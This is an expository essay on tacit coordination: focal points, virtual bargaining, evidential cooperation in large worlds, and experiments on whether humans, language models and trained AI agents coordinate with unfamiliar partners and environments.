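In the problems with blocks and numbers, an experimenter has already simplified the choice. *Choosing in a Large World* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2018) examines how players simplify a problem themselves. Two people who have to meet in Paris could go to any point in the city, at any altitude, but nobody considers all these possibilities. Larrouy and Lecouteux propose that each player first reduces the problem to a few acts, then compares them using a "checklist" of properties. The most salient property comes first, and later ones only break ties. At noon, "nice place to have lunch" may rank above "famous sight".

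Someone who works in Paris might first think of meeting at their usual restaurant. This works if the partner is a colleague who eats there too, but a stranger wouldn't know to go there. With another Parisian, the main commuter station, Châtelet–Les Halles, is better, and if the partner could be anyone, the Eiffel Tower is safest. The player therefore has to use the checklist they think both players share. They can put off deciding where to stand at the Eiffel Tower until they get there, which is how Savage thought people deal with large worlds.

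According to Larrouy and Lecouteux, people have matching checklists because they grew up with the same norms and routines. Parisians think of Châtelet because they have met there before, and each successful meeting strengthens the habit. This shared background may also be the source of a player's prior beliefs about a partner. The player starts by expecting the partner to choose their shared focal point, then checks whether that expectation is consistent with the partner's interests. Larrouy and Lecouteux offer this as a realistic account of how people think, and don't claim to prove that following a focal point is rational.

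Their second example, the Brexit negotiations, shows what can go wrong when two players reduce a problem differently. Suppose the UK cares about its economy and about migration, and assumes that the EU cares only about the EU's economy. The UK then sees three choices: offer a free trade area, stay in the single market, or make no offer. It expects the EU to accept any offer, since leaving without a deal would hurt both economies. So the UK offers free trade with limits on migration and waits for the EU to agree. Larrouy and Lecouteux say this was broadly the Leave campaign's reasoning.

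But the EU may also want to deter other members from leaving. If that comes first on its checklist, it may prefer no deal, because a struggling UK would be a warning to the others. The UK knew that the EU could refuse, but it had not considered this reason for refusing. It might therefore mistake a sincere refusal for a bluff and hold out for a deal that the EU will not accept.

### What would we have agreed?

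Misyak and colleagues suggest that people coordinate without an agreed plan through "virtual bargaining". Each asks what they would have agreed to if they had been able to talk, and acts on the answer if it is obvious to both. Two people moving a table may go to opposite ends without speaking, choosing the arrangement that takes the least walking. The result need not be fair. If one is a lazy despot and the other a servant, both know that the servant will take the longer route.

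Misyak and Chater (2014) proposed a formal theory of this in *Virtual bargaining*, and *Unwritten rules* slightly modifies it. An agreement is feasible if neither player's most profitable way of breaking it would hurt the other. Among the feasible agreements, the players choose the one that maximizes the product of their gains over a fallback equilibrium. In the first section's Stag Hunt, nobody gains by abandoning the stag, so hunting it together is feasible. If the fallback is hunting hare, each gains 1 from the agreement, and both hunt stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is not feasible, because the defector would gain 2 and the partner would lose 3. Virtual bargaining therefore helps players choose a good equilibrium but does not remove the temptation to defect.

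Virtual bargaining can also extend to situations that nobody planned for. No agreement about moving a table could cover every possible interruption, such as a fire alarm or an unexpected cocktail party in the way, but the movers can ask what they would agree to when one occurs. This resembles Kreps's idea of relying on principles, except that nobody has to state a principle beforehand. Earlier bargains serve as precedents. If the stronger person took the heavy end of the table, both may expect that person to take the larger suitcase too. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments suggesting that people sometimes use virtual bargaining to judge when someone may break a rule.

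A new situation may also resemble several precedents that support different choices. Both partners have to know the relevant facts, and each has to know that the other knows them. If only the servant has noticed wet paint on the despot's end of the table, the servant has to tell the despot before they can reach a different virtual bargain.

### Bananas and dice

In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) tested how quickly people adapt to what they both know. Each pair faced three boxes containing bananas or scorpions. The sender could see inside the boxes but could communicate only by placing tokens on them. The receiver then chose which boxes to open, and both wanted to find as many bananas as possible. Twenty-two students completed 64 rounds, with a new random partner each time.

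When there were two bananas and two tokens, senders marked both bananas 98 percent of the time. With only one token, they had to decide whether it should mean "open this" or "avoid this".

| Situation with two bananas, one scorpion and one token | How often senders marked the scorpion |
|---|---|
| **Receiver can open two boxes and knows there are two bananas** | 91% |
| **Receiver can open two boxes but can't see how many bananas there are** | 48% |
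| **Receiver knows there are two bananas but can open only one box** | 32% |

Marking the scorpion was the most common choice even the first time it made sense, so people hadn't learned it by trial and error. This is good evidence that strangers can reverse a signal's meaning when the situation changes. It is weaker evidence for bargaining, because the players had no conflict of interest and could have reached the same answer by asking which signal would work best.

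Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, studied a game in which two players' interests partly conflicted. In each of 30 rounds, both players decided whether to press a button. If only one pressed, that player got 7 points on average and the other got 3. Both got 1 if neither pressed and 0 if both did. One player was red and the other blue, and before each round they saw the roll of a die with red, blue and yellow faces. They could take turns fairly by letting the die decide who pressed, but they couldn't discuss this.

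A model in which players try to work out which tacit agreement their partner is following correctly predicted 67.0 percent of choices. A model in which they repeat whatever has worked before predicted 61.5 percent. Le Pargneux and colleagues tested both models on the same choices they had used to fit them, which favors the first because it has two adjustable parameters and the second has one. On one standard measure of fit, the first model was the best of those tested for 36 of the 118 players, and the second for 30. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters more heavily, the first was best for 24 players and the second for 30. Some people probably look for a tacit agreement, but many seem to play in other ways.

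### Predicting a focal point

If someone first measures what people notice, variable frame theory can predict what they will choose, rather than only explain afterward why they met at Grand Central Station. For example, if only a fifth of people saw the scratch on the block, the theory would predict that those who saw it would ignore it. Bacharach and Bernasconi report that their experiment confirmed most of the theory's claims. *Learning frames* (Daskalova and Vriend, 2021) later showed that a model of players who learn which frames to use fits the main patterns in existing data, though fitting known results is a less demanding test than predicting new ones.

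Larrouy and Lecouteux's theory is harder to test. It assumes that in every game, each player thinks the group finds exactly one option most salient. They admit that this is unconvincing in zero-sum games, and suggest letting players expect a random mixture instead. The theory does predict that focal points will differ between communities, as they do between tourists and Parisians, but we would have to know a community's checklist in advance to predict which option it will choose.

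The formal version of virtual bargaining makes definite predictions from payoffs but ignores the names of the options. It therefore treats all ten meeting places in New York as equally good and can't explain why people choose Grand Central. Misyak and colleagues list this as an open problem.

Focal points also work less well when interests conflict. Suppose meeting at Grand Central is worth 6 to Row and 4 to Column, and meeting at the public library is worth 4 to Row and 6 to Column. Row should go to Grand Central if the chance of Column going there is above 40 percent, but Column should go only if the chance of Row going there is above 60 percent. Grand Central has to be prominent enough to overcome Column's preference, and both have to believe that it is. Misyak and colleagues note that in experiments, focal points explain much less once the payoffs are unequal.

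### Do language models find the same focal points?

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues gave 12 open questions, such as "name any city", to 301 people in the United States and 16 language models. Some simply had to answer, some had to match a partner, and some had to give a different answer from their partner. The researchers paired people with people and models with models.

| How often two partners gave the same answer | Any answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
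|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Models matched each other far more often than people did, partly because they gave similar answers even when the task didn't require it. But they also changed their answers to match. They chose the number 1 about 6 percent of the time when any number would do and 79 percent of the time when they had to match, much like Mehta and colleagues' participants.

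These results don't show that a model would choose the same option as a person. When models had to name the same letter, half of their answers were "e", the most common letter in English text. If people tend to choose "A", a person and a model will often choose different letters. Telling a model that its partner was "another person" barely changed how often copies of the model matched each other, although its written reasoning mentioned a human partner more often.

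*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared over 20 models with the people in Bardsley's experiments. When trying to match, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favored central options and missed cultural cues. Asking them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement with one another to at least the human level. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

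Aharon and colleagues also tested models against people's recorded choices in a game with some conflict of interest. Two players on a board separately decide who should get each of several disks. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a player who gives each disk to whichever player is closer to it. It was better at avoiding disputes than the smaller GPT-oss-20B, and nearly all the benefit went to the people, who averaged 32.0 points with the larger model and 18.8 with the smaller one. The models averaged about 28.5 in both cases.

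Strong focal points are a disadvantage when partners need to choose differently. Copies of one model gave the same answer 27 percent of the time even when they were trying to differ. Agreement fell to 12 percent when Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 answers and pick one at random. In a worked example, two firms use AI to screen job applicants, and each system can study either CVs or cover letters. If the systems study different documents, 73 percent of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both study the same one, they make the same mistakes, and the share falls to 69 percent.

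## What is evidential cooperation in large worlds?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that agents can cooperate even if they are too far apart ever to affect each other. "Large" here refers to the physical universe, which may be so big that it contains many agents who reason much as we do. If so, our choices are evidence about theirs, so choosing to help them gives us reason to expect that they help others too, including us. The problem is also large in Savage's sense, because nobody can list these agents, their values or their circumstances.

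### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, argued that people who reason alike should cooperate even in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and called this "superrationality". Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applied the argument to the whole universe, using an example adapted from Hofstadter's.

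Suppose twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Each can reply C, which gives the other 19 people $2 each, or D, which gives the person replying $5. They care only about their own money. Whatever the others do, a person earns $5 more by replying D than by replying C. But everyone gets $38 if they all reply C, compared with $5 if they all reply D.

The letter also says that the organizer chose these 20 people because they think alike about such problems. If they were exact copies of one another, they would all send the same reply, so each would be choosing between $38 and $5. If they are only similar, replying C is worthwhile when it raises the probability that each of the others replies C by at least 13.2 percentage points, since 19 × 0.132 × $2 is about $5.

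Hofstadter compared the participants to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who figure out the answer rather than choose it. If careful reasoning leads one participant to C, it will lead the others there too, without one person's reply controlling the others. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which the embedded agents described earlier also followed.

The argument rarely applies on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a participant is about to mail in a choice to cooperate when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, says that 18 of the other 19 participants will defect. The participant's own choice now provides almost no further evidence about the others, so the participant switches to defecting. Everyone else hears a similar prediction and does the same. We can't get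 such predictions about civilizations beyond the reach of any signal, so our own reasoning may be the best evidence we have about theirs.

### From similar reasoners to distant ones

The argument for ECL has five premises.

1. The universe contains a great many agents who reason about cooperation in much the same way as we do.
2. Some of these agents have different values from ours.
3. Some of them care about what happens in our part of the universe, and agents can sometimes do a lot for other values at little cost to their own.
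4. If we act on a compromise between everyone's values, that is evidence that they do so too.
5. We should take such evidence into account when we choose.

So we should act on the compromise whenever the help we can then expect is worth more to us than what we give up.

The first premise could be true if space is infinite, or if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. Oesterheld supports the second by pointing out that decision theory is about how to achieve goals, whatever they are. Sadists who played the letter game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate. The third premise excludes some agents, such as a species that cares only about its own members and could not survive in our part of the universe.

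To illustrate the gains, Oesterheld imagines someone who wants only to reduce suffering, in a place with little suffering left. This person could reduce it slightly further or help create a flourishing society that agents with other values would value 100 times as much. Elsewhere, someone who cares only about art lives in a world full of art and suffering, and could relieve a lot of the suffering with little effort. If they reason alike, each has grounds to help the other's cause.

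Cooperation does not require agents to help the same agents that can help them. Suppose people stand in a line, each can help only those further down, and nobody knows their own position. The people they help can never repay them, but each person's choice to help is evidence that people further up the line help too. If everyone knew their position, the first person would have no reason to help, because nobody is further up the line. The second person could then expect no help from the first and would have no reason to help either, and so on down the line, much as in backward induction.

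### Gains from trade between two agents

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) develops a formal model of ECL, starting with two agents, Alice and Bob, who live in separate parts of the universe but each care about what happens in both. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit that either agent spends on Alice's projects gives her 1 unit of utility. Bob's projects have diminishing returns, so spending x units on them in one part of the universe gives him √(2x) units of utility.

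| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Each spends everything on their own projects** | 10 | 3.16 |
| **Each spends 1.85 units on Bob's projects and the rest on Alice's** | 11.31 | 3.84 |

Both gain because nobody has worked on Bob's projects where Alice lives, so a little spending there goes a long way.

They can't sign a contract, so each has to rely on the evidence that their own choice gives about the other's. By taking part, Alice gives up 1.85, and she gains 3.15 if Bob takes part too. This is worthwhile if her taking part makes Bob at least 59 percentage points more likely to do the same. Bob gives up 1.24 and gains 1.92 if Alice takes part, so he needs a difference of at least 65 points. If each thought the other was 80 percent likely to make the same choice, the difference would be 80 − 20 = 60 points, which is enough for Alice but not for Bob.

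### Why everyone should use the same weights

If everyone likes one outcome at least as much as another, a sensible compromise should not rank it lower. The economist John Harsanyi showed that any compromise meeting this condition amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Treutlein adds that all agents must use the same weights. Otherwise the outcome is not Pareto optimal, because they could have made someone better off without making anyone worse off. The proof assumes that utilities add up across places and that agents can make smooth trade-offs between one another's values.

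Suppose Alice counts 1 unit of Bob's utility as worth 1 unit of her own, while Bob counts it as worth 3 units of Alice's. Alice then spends 0.5 units on Bob's projects, and Bob spends 4.5. Bob's utility is 1 + 3 = 4, and Alice's is 9.5 + 0.5 = 10. If both had used a weight of 2, each would have spent 2 units on Bob's projects. Bob would still have got 2 + 2 = 4, but Alice would have got 8 + 3 = 11. With different weights, some of what Bob spent on his own projects would have helped them more if Alice had spent it instead.

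The weights are harder to choose. Giving everyone a weight of 1 doesn't settle the question, because utility has no natural unit, and multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 100 leaves his preferences unchanged. One remedy is to rescale utilities so that they all have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld considered this promising, but Treutlein shows that it can make an agent worse off. In the counterexample, one agent can give up 1 unit of utility so that another gains 3, and the other has nothing to offer in return. Their utilities already have equal variance, so maximizing the sum requires the first agent to make the sacrifice, even though it would do better by not taking part.

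Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without a compromise and never leaves any of them worse off. It produced the split in the table above, which corresponds to a weight of about 1.92 on Bob's utility. It also follows from a few simple axioms, so distant agents looking for a reasonable compromise might well find it. This makes it a possible focal point, but only for agents who already look for one in bargaining theory.

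Agents may also have to settle the weights before they know too much. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will soon control a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can take some cake or give the other agent 20 percent more than that amount. If the flavors are equally likely and each agent would otherwise take 1 unit, giving all the cake to whoever prefers its flavor raises each agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 2.2. But if they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing from the agreement and would rather leave. Oesterheld recommends acting on the policy one would have committed to beforehand, which decision theorists call being "updateless".

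### Not knowing who is out there

Alice and Bob know each other's values and resources. In Treutlein's full model, agents know only how many others there are, and have beliefs about each one's "type", meaning its values and circumstances. If utilities add up across n agents, the expected utility of an agent is

what it provides for itself + (n − 1) × the average it expects from each other agent.

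When n is very large, what an agent does for itself hardly matters. A compromise is good for Alice if the help she expects from agents with other values outweighs what she loses when agents who share her values compromise too.

The gains therefore depend on how common she thinks her own values are. Two of Treutlein's examples have two types with equal resources, and agents of each type think their own type is at least as common as the other. The table gives each type's gain from the Nash bargaining solution, calculated from Treutlein's formulas.

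| Chance that another agent shares one's values | Gain if utility is the square root of resources | Gain if utility is the logarithm of a billion units of resources |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 41% | 93% |
| **75%** | 5% | 30% |
| **90%** | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns to resources, the gains from cooperation almost vanish once agents think most others share their values. The gains fall more slowly with logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, so an agent loses little by giving resources away.

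The model greatly simplifies the problem. It assumes a finite number of agents, although ECL is most plausible in an infinite universe. It also assumes that all agents have the same list of types and the same prior over them, which makes it a small world in Savage's terms. Treutlein calls the shared prior unrealistic.

### Dependency equilibria

Nash equilibrium treats the players' choices as independent. Under that assumption, distant agents pursue their own values, because nothing they do affects what others provide. Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It is a set of shared beliefs about what everyone will do, in which the choices may depend on one another. Every action a player might take must be at least as good for that player as any alternative, given what each action indicates about the other players.

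In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players think there is a 99 percent chance that they will both cooperate and a 1 percent chance that they will both defect. Each player then expects a payoff of 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so both prefer to cooperate. This remains true however small the chance of mutual defection becomes, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. In the definition, that chance approaches zero rather than equaling zero because a player cannot infer anything about the other from an action that has zero probability.

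Treutlein generalized a theorem of Spohn's to games with uncertainty about types, showing that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore a dependency equilibrium, but so are many other compromises, much as the folk theorem allows many patterns of play. An outcome can also be a dependency equilibrium even if the players' beliefs are false, so Alice needs some other reason to believe that Bob will do as she does, and Bob needs one to believe the same of Alice.

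### When some agents would rather leave

A group of agents can also compromise among themselves and ignore the rest. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents each get a utility of 3 by acting alone. Agents 1 and 2 can do a lot for everyone, but agent 3 can do little for the other two. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. Agents 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have reason to leave the compromise with agent 3.

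An agreement that gave the three agents 5, 5 and 3 would be stable, since no group could make all its members better off by leaving. In another example, no stable agreement leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be acting alone.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone acts alone** | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **All three compromise** | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| **Only agents 1 and 2 compromise** | 8 | 8 | 5 |

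Agent 3 benefits from what the others do when they act alone and loses that benefit when they work together, so cooperation between some agents can harm others. Treutlein proves that a stable agreement always exists if utilities add up across places and any group that leaves expects the least favorable reasonable response from the others. But such an agreement may give agent 3 less than 15. Treutlein concludes that what agents would get by acting alone may be the wrong starting point for bargaining.

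### Weak evidence and rare reasoners

Distant agents are not our copies, so our choices may be very weak evidence about theirs. Agents who could read each other's programs could check how similar they are, but distant agents have to assume that they are similar. Oesterheld replies that large numbers make up for weak evidence. If our cooperating is evidence that each of a billion other agents is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators. It doesn't matter much if 99.99 percent of agents never reason this way, provided enough of the rest do.

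This reply works only if our choices are strong enough evidence about what agents with different values will do. Suppose there are a billion agents like Alice and a billion like Bob. If Alice's taking part makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to take part, she can expect ten million more Bobs to provide 3.15 each for her projects and ten million more Alices to give up 1.85 each, for a net gain of about 13 million. But if it makes each Bob only half a percentage point more likely to take part, she can expect a net loss of about 2.7 million. With more agents, that loss would be larger.

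Alice could be in this position if people with her values were more likely to reason as she does, or more likely to accept superrationality at all. Oesterheld doubts that values and ways of deciding are so closely correlated, since any decision theory can be used to pursue any goal. That shows that people with the same values can decide in different ways, but not how often they do. Treutlein's list of open problems includes the question of which agents' choices depend on ours, and how we could tell.

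Oesterheld finds it implausible that a choice would be evidence that others do the opposite, because learning that one agent had cooperated would normally lead us to expect more cooperation from others. Three or more agents also can't all do the opposite of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

### The causal objection

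Causal decision theorists accept that Alice's choice may be evidence about Bob's, but deny that this gives her a reason to help him. Because nothing she does can affect him, they think she should spend everything on her own projects. Oesterheld cites a survey of philosophers in which about 30 percent took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and only 20 percent took the evidential side. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take the causal side.

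A common argument for their view is that following the evidence can be foolish. Suppose a gene causes throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, while gum itself protects against abscesses. Chewing gum is then a sign of having the gene, but refusing it would only remove the protection. Oesterheld replies that distant agents' choices are correlated because the agents reason alike, whereas gum and abscesses are correlated because a gene causes both, and some decision theories count only the first kind of correlation as a reason to act. Oesterheld also replies that if people with the gene chew gum because they crave it, someone who decides by reasoning about the evidence learns little about their own genes from the decision.

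These replies defend evidential reasoning against one bad result, but they don't show that evidence without influence is a reason to act. The case of exact copies is more persuasive, since it is hard to see why anyone should choose $5 over $38. Even a causal decision theorist who expected to be copied tomorrow would have a reason to commit today to cooperating, because the commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. That reason doesn't apply to distant agents, whose reasoning has no causal connection to ours.

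Someone unsure which decision theory is right might still take part because of the stakes. Treutlein cites an argument of this kind by William MacAskill and colleagues. In the example with a billion Alices and a billion Bobs, Alice loses 1.85 by taking part if causal decision theory is right and gains about 13 million if evidential decision theory is right. Even a small chance that evidential decision theory is right may then seem enough reason to take part. But if her choice is better evidence about other Alices' choices than about the Bobs' choices, the same argument can favor staying out.

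### Guessing at values and compromises

We also can't help other agents without some idea of what they want. Oesterheld thinks we could make educated guesses by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values. We only need to help enough of the agents who reason as we do, so we don't have to identify the values of any particular species. A slightly wrong guess will still suit some agents if their values vary gradually, but it may help nobody if values form small, separate clusters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, has argued that a future shaped by almost all human values except our dislike of boredom could consist of one experience repeated forever. Oesterheld replies that even an imperfect attempt could avoid outcomes that other agents would find much worse.

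Even agents who know one another's values may settle on different compromises. If Alice gives Bob's utility a weight of 2 and Bob gives it a weight of 3, Alice ends up with 8.5, which is less than the 10 she would get by acting alone. Oesterheld argues that ordinary intuitions about fairness might be enough to secure many of the gains. Treutlein looks to bargaining theory instead, but leaves open how much agents would lose by choosing different solutions.

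Bargaining theory doesn't settle which outcome agents should compare the compromise with, either. If they start from the threats each could make, the Nash bargaining solution can leave someone worse off than an ordinary Nash equilibrium would. In one of Treutlein's games, a player gets 2.75 instead of 3. Treutlein suspects that threats matter less in ECL, where nobody makes any.

When Alice tries to work out what her choice indicates about Bob's, she also faces the regress described earlier, because each has to predict how the other reasons. Treutlein thinks it still makes sense for people to form rough beliefs about distant agents, and treats imagined bargaining as one way to improve those beliefs.

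### What would change in practice

Oesterheld recommends that people who accept ECL use a resource for other common values when it is very useful to those values and only mildly useful to their own. They should also favor projects that many value systems would welcome, and avoid harming other values for a small gain. People on opposite sides of a dispute should stop spending money to cancel out each other's efforts. Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control could give some of their funds to a cause they both support.

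Promoting one's own moral views would also make less sense, since this is evidence that agents elsewhere promote theirs. Oesterheld would rather promote moral reflection, tolerance of different values, and ordinary cooperation on Earth. Pretending to cooperate would be pointless, because no distant agent is watching, and a half-hearted effort is evidence of half-hearted efforts elsewhere.

Oesterheld thinks that perhaps the most important task is ensuring that our descendants and future superintelligent AI systems reason well about decision theory, because they will be better able to work out what distant agents value. Treutlein is more cautious and presents the model mainly as a contribution to theory, though one that might help estimate how much ECL could be worth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL, some of it done at the center, says that ECL is not currently one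 of the center's research priorities.

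## Do AI agents cooperate in situations and with partners they were not trained on?

Researchers can put AI agents that have never met into the same game and see whether they cooperate, even though nobody can observe how distant agents reason. Suppose a company trains two warehouse robots together. Pairing one of them with another company's robot tests cooperation with a new partner, and rearranging the shelves tests cooperation in a new environment. Doing both at once most closely resembles the conditions of a large world.

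Researchers study cooperation with new partners under two names, zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork. In zero-shot coordination, two separately trained agents have to work together with no time to learn about each other. Both know the game and have been trained to play with strangers. In ad hoc teamwork, as *JaxAHT* (2026) defines it, an agent joins competent teammates whose behavior it doesn't know and has to adapt to them as it goes along.

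### Private conventions

Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself and learns whatever raises its score. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. But in a cooperative game, the copies can settle on any convention that works, and then neither gains by trying another. An agent that trained separately may have settled on a different convention.

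*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tested AI agents with new partners in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints about the color or rank of each other's cards, and together can score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners, but only 2.52 with agents that had trained separately by the same method. One agent hinted at the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

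Other-Play is a training method that prevents many of these conventions. Suppose two players score only if they both pull the same one of ten levers. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the 1-point levers, but a stranger has probably learned to pull a different one, so two strangers match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

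Other-Play shuffles the labels of the equivalent levers separately for each player in every training game. An agent can't coordinate by always pulling "lever 3", because its partner's lever 3 is usually a different lever. Only the 0.9 lever has a unique payoff, so both players learn to pull it and earn 0.9 with any stranger who trained the same way. The 0.9 lever works like a focal point, but the agents find it from the payoffs and don't need names or a shared culture.

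The colors in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them. They also tried an extra task in which the agent learned to predict whether its own cards were safe to play.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Self-play and Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play and extra task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
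| **All three** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-Play has two main limits. Its designers have to tell it which labels are interchangeable, and it can't choose between options that are equally good but not equivalent. Suppose there are two unusual levers, one that always pays 0.9 and one that pays 1.8 half the time. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out either lever, so two agents may learn to choose different ones. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved that this problem makes Other-Play suboptimal, and that adding a tie-breaking rule makes it optimal. But they concluded that adding the rule defeats the purpose of zero-shot coordination, which was supposed to work without arbitrary tie-breaking.

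### Training in many kitchens

Other researchers tried to prepare agents for strangers by giving them more varied training partners. They often used the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players carry ingredients to a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for a shared reward. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) used a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a pool of self-play agents taken from different stages of their learning.

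Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead. They trained agents by ordinary self-play in randomly generated kitchens, with the pots, plates, ingredients and delivery points in different places. The generator can produce about 10^17 kitchens. For comparison, they trained other agents in a single kitchen by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, or E3T, which makes the training partner act partly at random. Each method used 3 billion training steps.

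In 100 new kitchens with unfamiliar partners, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero. They had learned sequences of moves, such as going to the third cell from the left, which don't work once the pot has moved. The cross-environment agents could still make soup. They also scored higher than the other agents with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens, averaging 130.5 points, even though only the other agents had trained there. Further training in one standard kitchen raised their scores there but lowered them in new kitchens.

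Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The cross-environment agents scored higher with people than the Fictitious Co-Play agents did, but lower than the E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. People still found the cross-environment agents more adaptable and less frustrating. These agents also bumped into people less often, and Jha and colleagues think they may have learned this as a general norm from working in many kitchens.

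Jha and colleagues' agents may have learned to handle unfamiliar positions more than to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, because training in random kitchens also exposes agents to many more positions. In *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), agents did much better with unfamiliar partners in the original Overcooked once their training included the kinds of positions that such partners might lead them into. Gessler and colleagues concluded that agents fail there mostly because they reach unfamiliar positions, not because coordination is hard. Jha and colleagues' new kitchens also resembled the standard five, with the same recipe and wall patterns.

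Gessler and colleagues built a harder version of Overcooked in which partners sometimes have to work out a way to communicate during the game. Many trained agents still have difficulty adapting during play. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents meant to learn about new teammates from the history of play. These agents often did worse than simple random baselines.

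### Unfamiliar company

Partners in Hanabi and Overcooked share a goal. To test agents whose interests partly conflict, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios that call for trust, reciprocity or forgiveness. As *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains, the agents have already trained in the environment, and only the social situation is new. Melting Pot later became a contest, and the 2024 Concordia contest for language-model agents was modeled on it.

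*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which all had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams therefore competed on the code around the model, which could give an agent a memory or a way of reasoning about its options. Another language model ran the story and decided what happened after each action.

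The agents faced five kinds of situations: haggling over prices, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to join a strike, negotiating an alliance between two villages, and playing social dilemmas on a reality show. In some scenarios, copies of the agent made up the majority and had to keep cooperation going despite a few outsiders. In others, the agent was the outsider and had to fit in with the group. The teams could practice on public scenarios, but the final test used 14 new ones with different places, times and partners.

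The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score in each scenario) to 1 (the best). Only five clearly beat a simple baseline agent designed to be rational. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that the organizers had labelled before the contest as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior.

The average score is hard to interpret because a perfect score may be impossible with stubborn partners. Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tuned their agents to those scenarios. Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024, so the contest is weak evidence about what language models can do now.

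### How current models treat strangers

By 2026 researchers had tested many stronger models, mostly in short games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a version of the travelers' game. In a single round, all the recent models always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Repeating the game increased cooperation, but cooperation fell sharply when partners varied. Letting the models agree on payments or let a mediator choose for them worked better.

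In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 well-known games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used in the first section and the two options labeled with neutral letters.

| Model | Cooperation rate overall | Cooperation rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 56.9% |
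| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro may have cooperated only to keep a good reputation, as in the argument of Kreps and his coauthors. Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may just not have applied backward induction. Affonso notes that the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

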